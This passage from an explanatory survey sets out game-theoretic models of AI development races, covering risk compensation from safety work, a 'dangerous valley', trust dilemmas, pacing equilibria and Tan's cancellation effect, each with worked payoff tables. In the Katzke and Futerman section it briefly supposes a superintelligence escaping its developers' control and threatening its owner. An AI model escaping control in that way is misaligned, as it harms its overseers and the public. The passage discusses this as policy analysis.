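| 20 | 18% | 19 | 39% | 4 | 82% |

With the cap on capability, survival falls and then rises as the technology becomes safer. Up to S = 5, the laboratory adds enough capability to more than offset each safety improvement. Beyond that, it cannot add more capability, so only the direct effect of each improvement remains. From the bottom row of the capped columns upwards, risk rises and then falls, as Stafford and colleagues found in a race, although this laboratory has no rival.

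Aeroplanes have been through both halves of the U. Trammell argues that if they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than today. Once they were safe enough for airlines, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on any given flight. Passengers gain little from a reckless pilot beyond a slightly cheaper ticket, so there was little reason to offset these improvements by taking more risks. In NASCAR, driving slightly faster can decide who wins. Trammell suspects that this explains much of the difference between racing drivers and everyone else in how far they offset safety improvements.

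The sharp corner at S = 5 comes from the hard cap. Trammell expects a smoother curve in practice, because making planes 1 per cent safer would presumably increase flying or carelessness, but by much less than 1 per cent.

### The dangerous valley

The laboratory in this model is acting in its own interest. Its expected payoff rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.21 at S = 2, even though the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 39 per cent. Whether anyone else should welcome the change depends on how much they would lose in a catastrophe.

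Suppose the public gets the same benefit C from the technology but values life without it at 10 instead of 1. At S = 1 the laboratory deploys nothing risky, and the public's expected payoff is 10. At S = 2 the payoff falls to 6.7, and with the cap of 4 it returns to 10 only when S reaches about 12. At every level of safety in between, the public is worse off than if the technology had been too dangerous to use.

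*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley problem" in AI alignment, the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. Even a selfish developer would not deploy a very badly aligned system, because the developer would lose too much in a catastrophe. A very well aligned system is fairly safe to release. Between these extremes, the developer gains from deployment while society loses, because the developer keeps much of the profit but bears only part of the harm, and the rest falls on others.

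To address this problem, Guest and colleagues suggest that a regulator could refuse a licence for a system that is worth the risk only to its developer, or that developers could agree in advance to share extraordinary profits. They also want to limit how many actors can deploy a system on their own authority, by restricting access to computing power and improving protection against theft. They still expect alignment research to be very beneficial if funders keep the problem in mind.

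### What competition adds

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) begins with a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. The puzzle is why, a few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, uses a curve to show the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. The breakthrough raises the curve, so a company that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. But the company can also move along the new curve, accepting more risk for higher performance, and it may have to if its rivals do.

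The whole benefit of safer technology can disappear, as another simple contest illustrates. Two rivals choose performance levels C₁ and C₂. Each one's chance of winning is its share of the total, and they avoid a shared disaster with probability exp(−(C₁ + C₂)/S), where a higher S means safer technology. The payoffs are those of the small game, with enmity of 2/3. When both rivals are at the same level C, a small increase in one's performance raises its expected payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(4C) by improving its odds of winning, and lowers it at a rate of 1/S by adding risk. These effects balance at the equilibrium, C = S/4. The total risk is therefore 1 − exp(−1/2), or 39 per cent, at every level of S.

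Doubling the safety work doubles both rivals' performance and changes nothing else. Unlike Trammell's laboratory, which benefited from its extra capability, neither rival gains from the increase. Each still wins half the time, and its expected payoff stays at 0.40. If both had kept performance close to zero, each could have had an expected payoff of almost 0.67.

The improvement lowers the risk once the rivals can no longer increase performance. If nobody can go above 4, they reach that limit at S = 16, and the risk falls to 22 per cent by S = 32. Modeling Cooperation calls the limit a performance boundary and finds the same pattern in the app, where small safety insights may not reduce the risk until the cost of alignment has fallen far enough. A safety discovery might also lead researchers to push the boundary outwards, which the app does not model. Even companies already at the boundary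 would then compensate to some extent.

Total risk can also rise. Suppose each rival starts with one unit of risk-free performance that counts towards winning. Each then adds S/4 − 1 units of risky performance. At S = 4 they add nothing and the race is safe, but the risk is 22 per cent at S = 8 and 31 per cent at S = 16.

Modeling Cooperation says the unlikely edge case in the app's model relies on two assumptions: the safety improvement works at all levels of performance, and who wins depends on performance according to a particular formula. A fix that protected only weaker systems would give neither rival a reason to build a stronger one. Using the one-actor model, Trammell similarly advises making the system that would be deployed anyway much safer, without doing the same for the more capable system that the actor is holding back out of fear.

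*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how large a partial offset might be, using a scenario in which three AI laboratories compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable, while its spending on safety stays fixed. At the start they devote 50 per cent to capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. These figures come from the scenario, and Gan does not offer them as estimates.

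Making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk to 63 per cent if the laboratories carried on as before. Instead, they raise capability spending to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Over a range of larger improvements, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. The laboratories have less reason to slow down because an extra month of safety research is worth less once research has already removed much of the risk.

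Less productive safety research does not slow the race. When Gan lowers its productivity by a quarter, waiting adds too little safety to be worthwhile, so the laboratories put all the computing power they can into capability, and the risk rises to 89 per cent.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. If it led every laboratory to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, and the rest went into capability, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common limit on capability research, the risk would be 4 per cent.

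Cheaper computing power may also make a race safer or more dangerous, because companies can use it for safety as well as performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that buy computing power and divide it between the two. In the model, α is how fast safety grows with the computing power used for it, β is the same for performance, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a competitor multiplies both amounts of computing power by c, its safety is multiplied by c to the power α − θβ. When competitors are identical, more expensive computing power makes the race safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β, which means that increasing both amounts in the same proportion makes systems less safe.

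A subsidy to one competitor can bring the risk as close to zero as one likes, if it is large enough that the others can hardly compete. A small subsidy may increase the risk. Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations by hand, so these results are patterns found in computer calculations over many sets of numbers, not proofs.

### Whether anyone is holding back

Risk compensation can occur only if developers are holding back. A reader of Trammell's post objected that AI developers show little "meaningful restraint" and may never show more, with the world carrying on "approximately full steam ahead until it gets death or glory". In that case, developers have no restraint to relax when the technology becomes safer, and safety work is simply good. Modeling Cooperation makes the same point about its model. Safety improvements may be most useful there when companies do not care about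 safety, because such companies are already at the performance boundary.

Trammell largely accepted this as a description of 2024 and took no firm view on how large the effect would be for AI, but replied that compensation could become stronger later. AI systems in 2024 were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so fear was not keeping developers far below what they would otherwise have built. If they could one day build something that offered utopia at a serious risk of catastrophe, fear might hold them well short of what they were able to build, and compensation is strongest when it does. Even then, developers would usually take some time to exploit a safety improvement, and the risk would be lower in the meantime.

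The objection is convincing for developers who are already going as fast as they can. It is a weaker reason to ignore compensation altogether, because many people who want more safety work also want developers to slow down, and the more developers slow down, the more room there is for compensation. Trammell suggests adding safety work while capping capability. In the example with k = 1, raising S from 2 to 10 lowers the chance of survival from 61 to 41 per cent if the laboratory can choose its capability freely. If a regulator holds capability at 1, the same safety work raises the chance of survival to 90 per cent.

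## When danger makes mutual restraint possible

The two versions of the laboratory example near the start are a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory races whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In the coordination game, each does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Danger can turn the first into the second, because a laboratory that races alone is still exposed to the risk it creates.

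### The danger at which the game changes

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when danger makes mutual restraint possible. In their model, two countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people at most economic and military tasks. Each chooses either a baseline programme or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first country to develop AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected loss of c from a possible catastrophe, whoever wins.

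A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The higher chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating reduces the country's payoff by c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds c, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium if c exceeds the gain.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 8 = 2. A country's expected payoffs are then as follows:

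| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates while the rival stays at baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Stays at baseline while the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. When c is 3, it prefers to stay at baseline if its rival does, but still prefers to accelerate if its rival accelerates.

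Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. Once one country accelerates, both bear the full expected loss, so the other would lower its chance of winning by holding back without reducing its risk. This differs from the Careful/Fast game, where a careful winner could prevent the disaster. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the danger, which would change the game.

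Countries can also reconsider as the race goes on. In a repeated version of the model, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, and both countries then choose again. Suppose each holds back until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for ever, a strategy known as a grim trigger. If both programmes bring the same profits along the way, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

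c ≥ (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

With p at 0.9, the expected loss needed for restraint falls from 2 to 0.2, because a country that breaks away has only one round's advantage before its rival follows. The threat that the rival will follow deters a country only if the rival would notice the breakaway. Restraint also becomes harder if an accelerated programme earns more before AGI arrives.

### How much trust restraint takes

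In the one-round game, a country doesn't have to be certain that its rival will hold back. If it thinks the rival will do so with probability q, staying at baseline is at least as good as accelerating when

q ≥ (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

With the numbers above, if c is below 2, q would have to exceed 100 per cent, so no amount of trust is enough. If c is 3, q has to be at least two thirds, and if c is 20, it only has to be 10 per cent. Greater danger therefore still helps once mutual restraint is possible, because each country needs less confidence in the other.

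Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this kind of coordination game a trust dilemma and apply it to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence argue that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman reply that this same power would make racing for it very dangerous. A rival that expected to lose might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat the world's armies might escape control and threaten its owner. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democracy.

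In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A lone racer gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. A state then does better on average by holding back if its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. They conclude that an agreement could work even if verification is far from perfect.

Those payoffs already assume that winning the race is worth little. Another example in the same paper shows how much that assumption matters. The United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence it built would escape control. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that just as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would too.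 This example counts only the danger of losing control. Katzke and Futerman require much less confidence because they also count the dangers of war and of concentrated power at home, so their conclusion depends on whether governments take those dangers seriously.

Inspections can build trust, but they can also reveal military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be easier to monitor than most military AI because it would require enormous data centres that foreign governments could observe from outside. They concede that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power.

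In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), states may be unevenly matched, and the outcome depends on both the capability gap and the risk of catastrophe. When the risk is too low to deter either state, fear of being overtaken drives both to race. When the risk is higher, both may prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other will exploit it. A frontrunner that fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway may choose to pause.

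### A safety threshold that moves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* followed several public calls in 2026 to slow AI development. In it, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents what researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

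Nothing can go wrong while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at a hazard rate that may rise with the distance between them. A hazard of 0.9, for example, means that the chance of disaster in the next hundredth of a unit of time is about 0.9 per cent. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns profits at the rate

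exp(αA₁ − βA₂),

where α measures how much its own progress helps it and β how much the rival's progress hurts it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Two tied firms on the threshold can stay safe for ever by moving at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Their profits then grow at the rate g(α − β). If both race, profits grow at α − β, which is faster by (1 − g)(α − β). With a constant hazard, racing is worth this extra growth only if the hazard is lower, because the hazard is the rate at which the firms lose everything. That gives the lower cutoff in the paper's Theorem 1:

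(1 − g)(α − β).

Below that threshold, pacing cannot last, because either firm can switch to racing and do at least as well as if both had raced, whatever its rival does.

The upper cutoff comes from a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to speed g, it gives up (1 − g)α of growth. The rival's speed is the same either way, so β drops out. In return, the leader avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. It gains by slowing down when the hazard is above

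(1 − g)α.

Between the cutoffs, both pacing and universal racing are equilibria. The width of this range is (1 − g)β, so players' expectations of each other matter more when a rival's progress does more harm. If the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

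With α fixed, greater enmity (a larger β) lowers the danger needed for pacing and leaves the upper cutoff unchanged, whereas in the Careful/Fast game it raised both thresholds. Because firms can respond at once, neither can get far ahead by breaking away, and a larger β makes the resulting race less attractive to both.

### Why a leader would slow down

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold, with a lead of 0.1. It can race at once, or move at speed g while its rival races and catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table gives the leader's payoffs for a discount rate of 3, relative to its current rate of profit.

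| Hazard | Race at once | Slow down, then both race | Slow down, then both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 | racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 | either |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 | pacing, but not universal racing |

At a hazard of 0.3, the leader would rather race even if slowing down led to permanent safety. At 0.9, it slows down if it expects the rival to start pacing after catching up. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it does slightly better by racing at once, because slowing down would trade its lead for only a brief period of safety. At 1.2, even that brief period is worth losing the lead.

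The leader has this power because only the frontier creates danger. A follower adds no risk by racing to catch up, and it can make the race safer by slowing down only if that changes what the leader does. Two tied firms are in a similar position, since either can push the frontier forward alone.

Above the upper cutoff, however, a firm can no longer credibly threaten to race regardless of what its rival does. If the rival slowed down, the firm would become the leader, and a leader would rather slow down too. This is why enough danger rules out universal racing here but never does in the model of Abraham and colleagues, where each country commits to a programme without seeing the other's choice.

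Restraint has to begin early, because capabilities above the safety threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. Even a danger that would have kept firms at the threshold may not bring them back once they have passed it. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two tied firms keep racing under the pacing strategy if the frontier is more than about 0.06 above the threshold, a distance they could cover in an eighth of a unit of time. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is about 0.09.

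Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.3 is enough to make pacing possible. In Trammell's model, by contrast, safety work leads the laboratory to take more risk. The results differ because safety work lets Fudenberg and Koh's firms advance faster without leaving the safe region, so they gain less from leaving it. With a constant hazard, running ahead is as dangerous as before. If the hazard rises with distance, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that in their model this never outweighs the smaller reward for racing.

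### Threats, promises and hidden progress

The cutoffs apply to Markov strategies, which rule out promises or threats based on past behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also study all subgame-perfect equilibria, in which strategies can depend on everything that has happened, as long as each firm would want to follow its strategy at every point.

When the danger is below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing by threatening a permanent race if either breaks away, because both prefer that race to pacing. If they also discount the future heavily enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium from a tie on the threshold is a permanent race. In the example with a hazard of 0.3, this happens only if the discount rate is above 4.7.

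At higher levels of danger, firms can benefit from basing their choices on past actions without making anyone safer. In part of the range where both pacing and racing are equilibria, patient firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Each firm accepts the other's turn because its own will follow. Firms that cooperate to raise their profits may therefore choose some danger over none.

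Fudenberg and Koh also find that the probability of disaster by any given date has an upper limit in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. This holds when the firms start level on the threshold, safety advances at more than half the maximum speed, and the discount rate exceeds α. A firm can always guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing, because its rival also wants to avoid disaster. An equilibrium with too high a chance of disaster would leave the firms with less than that minimum, so it cannot exist.

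This assumes each firm sees the other's progress immediately, but AI companies often have more capable systems internally than the public can use. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag, L, before an internal system becomes visible and starts to create profit and risk. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

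With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | any lag |

If a unit of time were a year, firms would have to detect a breakaway within about a month at a hazard of 0.6 and within about seven months at 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the detection lag by letting an outside evaluator track their internal research. For this version of the game, they use ordinary Nash equilibrium, which does not require threats to be credible. Under it, joint racing is a possible outcome at every level of danger.

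*Racing to Ruin*, their companion model, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart and that each firm is uncertain what kind of rival it faces. If two firms know each other to be rational and can monitor each other perfectly, neither goes beyond the point at which it would stop even if its rival stood still. At that point, either firm can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. If the firms learn of each other's actions slowly enough, both may instead race until disaster strikes.

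Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that rational firms would prefer to stop together at once, but each thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. When the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

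Better monitoring does not always help in this model. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may wait for that confirmation before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, although even faster detection restores it.

### When rivals can learn from each other's deployments

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster ruins both firms. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study private disasters, in which the firm that deploys an unsafe system pays for part of the damage, its rival pays nothing, and the public bears the rest.

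Two firms each have an AI system that is unsafe with probability d. In the first of two periods, each firm can deploy its system or test it privately. A safe system always passes the test, but an unsafe one may pass too. An unsafe system causes a disaster as soon as the firm deploys it, and the firm then withdraws it. A safe system earns 1 per period if it is the only system on the market.

Suppose the firm's liability for a disaster is also 1 and both periods count equally. A lone firm that deploys early expects to make 1 − 2d in the first period, which is a loss once d exceeds 50 per cent. The danger levels below are high because this liability is low. With a liability of 9, the loss would begin at 10 per cent.

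A firm may still deploy at a loss to get a first-mover advantage. If its system proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when its rival enters in the second period. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to user data that improves the system, the use of AI in developing the next model, and the cost of switching to another provider.

If tests are perfect, waiting costs the firms nothing as a pair, so their joint profit is highest when both wait. But each is tempted to get a head start. Suppose the early firm keeps 80 per cent of the market and the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. The expected value of the head start is 0.3 × (1 − d), which has to cover the first-period loss. Both firms deploy early if d is between 50 and about 57 per cent. Between 57 and 62 per cent, they either both deploy early or both wait. Above 62 per cent, each waits whatever the other does.

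The middle range exists because a firm has more reason to deploy early when its rival does too. If both deploy early, they split the market, which halves each firm's expected first-period loss but leaves the advantage at stake unchanged. Choi and colleagues call this the fear of missing out.

Correlated risks make premature deployment more likely when tests are perfect. AI companies build their systems in similar ways, so if one system is safe, the other probably is too. A firm with a safe system therefore expects to face a competitor later, which makes a head start worth more. If the risks in the example were independent, the boundaries would fall from 57 and 62 per cent to 53 and 56 per cent.

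When tests are imperfect, correlated risks also let firms learn from each other. A firm can wait, see whether its rival's system causes a disaster, and judge its own system accordingly. Suppose a test catches 75 per cent of unsafe systems, the risks are perfectly correlated and d is 63 per cent. If one firm deploys early, its expected payoff is 0.036 and the waiting firm's is 0.074, for a total of 0.110. If both wait, each expects 0.047, for a total of 0.094. The pair would earn more if one firm went first, but neither wants to because the first firm earns less than it would if both waited.

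Choi and colleagues also consider the general case, with imperfect tests and any degree of correlation. With liability of 1 and an 80 per cent market share for the first mover, firms may deploy prematurely when d is between 50 and about 62 per cent, and may deploy too little in the first period when d is between about 62 and 73 per cent. Whether either problem arises depends on the correlation and the accuracy of the tests. Above about 73 per cent, neither firm deploys in the first period, and neither would gain from coordinating. These boundaries assume that the firms settle on the more profitable equilibrium when there are several. Allowing for fear of missing out makes premature deployment considerably more common.

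"Too little" here means too little for the firms' joint profit. If a disaster does enough harm to the public and both periods count equally, society does best when neither firm deploys early, so it benefits from the firms' reluctance to go first.

### How far danger can replace trust

In each of these models, actors hold back only if the danger outweighs what they could gain from a lead. When the danger is in an intermediate range, they also need to expect the rival to hold back. The models differ on whether enough danger can make actors hold back without that expectation. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, it cannot, because a country that holds back alone does not reduce the shared risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it can make a leader hold back, but only until the rival catches up. In the model of Choi and colleagues, it can make each firm hold back, because disasters are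 private and a firm that waits avoids its own disaster whatever the rival does.

All of these models assume that the actors perceive the danger correctly. If the true hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's example is 1.2 but both firms believe it is 0.3, they race as if it were 0.3. Correcting only one firm's belief may not help much. If that firm is in the lead, it will slow down, and the race will be safe until the other catches up. If it is level or behind, its caution leaves the other firm, which still underestimates the danger, to advance the frontier.

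## When danger does not restrain the racers

An actor cannot escape a shared disaster by letting its rival go first, so Tan concludes that the prospect of a worse disaster restrains nobody, even if every actor knows exactly how bad it would be. His main example is the race for AGI, but he expects the argument to hold also for autonomous weapons, weapons in space and synthetic biology, wherever the winner takes nearly everything and a failure would hurt everyone. He first posted the argument in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

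According to the standard theory of investment, a firm considering an irreversible and risky project usually does better to wait, and the more it could lose, the longer it should wait. But waiting protects a firm only from its own mistakes, not from those of its rivals.

### How the harm cancels out

Suppose two rivals can each deploy a technology worth V. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost of I. With probability d, the danger of the technology, the deployment ends in a disaster that does harm H to each of them. Otherwise the follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest. Their expected payoffs are

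- leader: (1 − d)(1 − S)V − dH − I
- follower: (1 − d)SV − dH.

The expected harm, dH, appears in both lines. An actor choosing between the two roles compares them by subtracting one from the other, and the harm disappears. Leading is better when

V > I / ((1 − d)(1 − 2S)).

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The right-hand side is his preemption threshold, the value at which each rival would rather deploy than let the other deploy. In the table, V is 50, I is 10, d is 20 per cent, and S is 0 because the winner takes everything.

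| Harm to each actor (H) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Gain from leading | Preemption threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −20 | 30 | 12.5 |
| 200 | −10 | −40 | 30 | 12.5 |
| 400 | −50 | −80 | 30 | 12.5 |

The size of the harm cancels out of the formula, but the probability of disaster, d, remains because the leader collects the prize only if nothing goes wrong. Its influence is weak. If d rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, still far below the technology's value of 50. The probability would have to exceed 80 per cent before either rival preferred to follow. If deployment cost nothing, leading would be the better choice unless disaster were certain.

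Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A government that decides against a first strike can expect to survive, as long as its enemy is also deterred, so the harm from a nuclear war counts only against striking. With the same numbers and H at 200, a successful first strike would have to be worth at least 62.5 to justify the risk, and this threshold rises with H. In Tan's account of the AGI race, holding back offers no such safety because the rival deploys instead.

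### The suicide region

A lone developer with no rival would deploy only if it expected to gain, which means that the leader's payoff has to be positive:

V > (I + dH) / ((1 − d)(1 − S)).

Tan calls this the survival threshold. When V lies between the preemption threshold and the survival threshold, the race is in what he calls the suicide region. Each rival deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss from following. In the table, this happens when H is 200 or 400.

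Greater harm raises the survival threshold but doesn't change the preemption threshold, so the region between them widens. It runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when H is 100, and from 12.5 to 112.5 when H is 400. The rivals are no more willing to deploy at the higher level of harm, but there is a wider range of values over which deploying leaves them worse off than if the technology did not exist.

As evidence, Tan points out that the United States and China sped up their AI programmes in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning of extinction. That fits his model, but the people in charge may have thought the experts were wrong, and models in which danger does restrain racers also predict a race in that case.

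Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race, though some people expect such a "Chernobyl moment" to restrain the racers. His examples are a trading system that sets off a global financial collapse, a program that balances an electricity grid by cutting power to hospitals, and terrorists who use a freely available model to design a pathogen. Such a disaster might convince both sides that H is larger than they had thought, but H has no effect on when they deploy. The disaster would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

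People would probably learn something about d as well as H from a real accident, and a higher d raises the preemption threshold. But in the example, the rivals would keep racing even if an accident raised both their estimates of d from 20 to 50 per cent. The cancellation is also exact only if the disaster is equally likely whoever leads. An actor that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry.

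### Charging the leader or sharing the prize

Since the harm fails to deter because both roles bear it equally, Tan looks for ways to make them unequal. One is to charge the leader alone. If a disaster costs the leader an additional private liability, the preemption threshold in a winner-takes-all race rises to

(I + d × liability) / (1 − d).

Tan compares this with the choice of a planner who adds up both actors' payoffs. The planner counts the harm twice, once for each actor, and deploys only when V exceeds (I + 2dH)/(1 − d). The two expressions are equal when the liability is 2H. With H at 200, a liability of 400 raises the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 112.5. The planner ignores everyone outside the race, so a liability that covered harm to the public would have to be larger.

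No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and after an extinction nobody would be left to collect. Tan therefore proposes that developers hand over money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because this loss is certain, it can also be smaller. In the example, forfeiting 80 for sure deters as much as a 20 per cent chance of paying 400. Even so, he regards the 2H rule more as a direction for policy than as a sum a regulator could demand. Any liability raises the threshold, but an actor that expects to lose its independence if it comes second may decide that winning is worth the forfeited money.

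The other remedy reduces the reward for coming first. A windfall clause, an agreement to share extraordinary profits from AI, would increase the follower's share S. Preemption then starts at the planner's threshold if S is

dH / (I + 2dH).

The required share is 44 per cent when H is 200 and 47 per cent when H is 400. It never reaches half, however bad the disaster, because with an equal split the follower gets as much as the leader without paying for deployment. Smaller concessions achieve little. Giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the threshold only from 12.5 to 25.

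Sharing the prize prevents either rival from deploying at an expected loss, but liability does not. If the follower gets 44 per cent of the prize, both rivals break even at a value of 112.5. With a liability of 400 and no sharing, the leader also deploys at 112.5, even though it expects to lose 40, the same as the follower. If the liability payment is counted as a transfer, however, the two rivals together no longer expect a loss.

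In Tan's account, inspections help until the race is nearly over. An actor that can see its rival is years from deploying has no need to preempt, so it can wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. Near the finish, an actor that is behind may learn from inspections that it is about to lose everything, and it may rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine inspections with prize sharing.

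### When firms race at a loss

Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*. Firms split limited resources between speed and safety, and their completion times are random. The chance of catastrophe depends on how much the first firm to finish has put into speed relative to safety. If a catastrophe occurs, every firm suffers a large loss. Otherwise, the winner takes a prize.

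With more competitors, each firm's speed has less effect on who wins, which weakens its reason to race. But each firm is also less likely to win, and its own recklessness harms it only if it does, so it has less reason to be careful. On balance, splitting the same resources among more firms speeds up the industry and raises the risk. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to be worse off when AGI arrives. Dziuda explained why in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that dropped out would still be hit by a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

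The critical number also determines whether extra resources make the race safer. If every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk falls when there are few firms and rises when there are many. A simple version of the model, meant only as an illustration, shows why. Suppose the prize is worth 1, every firm loses 1 in a catastrophe, and the winner's chance of causing one equals the share of its resources it spent on speed. Firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year. A firm that spent everything on speed would take ten years on average to finish with a small budget and one year with a large one.

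| Firms | Risk with small budgets | Risk with large budgets | What each firm expects from AGI's arrival, with large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% | gain of 0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | nothing |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | loss of 0.14 |

Speeding up improves a firm's odds of winning, but it also ends the race sooner. In a race between two firms, each expects to gain from the race ending, so each has some reason to hurry. With larger budgets, the race will end soon anyway, so hurrying is less valuable and the firms shift spending towards safety. In a race between five firms, each expects to lose from the race ending, so each has some reason to delay it. With larger budgets, one firm's slowness hardly delays the end, so the firms shift spending towards speed. With three firms, the expected payoff is zero, so it doesn't matter when the race ends.

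None of the five racers would do better by dropping out. Allowing for the delay before AGI arrives, each has an expected payoff of about −0.13 if it stays in the race and −0.26 if it drops out while the others continue.

Danger still deters firms here, unlike in Tan's model, because a firm that wins can make disaster less likely by having been careful. If each of the five firms loses 10 instead of 1 in a catastrophe, they cut the share they spend on speed, and the risk falls from 28 to 6 per cent. But this caution falls well short of offsetting the greater harm, and each firm now expects to lose 0.40 when AGI arrives.

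Restricting computing power may therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, firms also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to cut corners. A single firm may also help by publicly committing to a slower, safer programme, since its rivals should then slow down too. Enmity gives countries an additional reason to race, because they want to stop a rival from winning.

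### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan's scenario of three competing laboratories also illustrates how much faster firms might move under competition than if they chose a speed together. The laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 per cent.

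In Gan's model, a laboratory keeps slowing down as long as another month of delay removes enough hazard. One point is a hazard of 0.01, or roughly a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe when the total is small. Under the common rule, a month of delay has to remove only 0.25 points. A laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, which triples the requirement to 0.75 points. The chance to win the commercial prize raises it to 8.3 points.

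Gan then removes each of these two forces from the race in turn.

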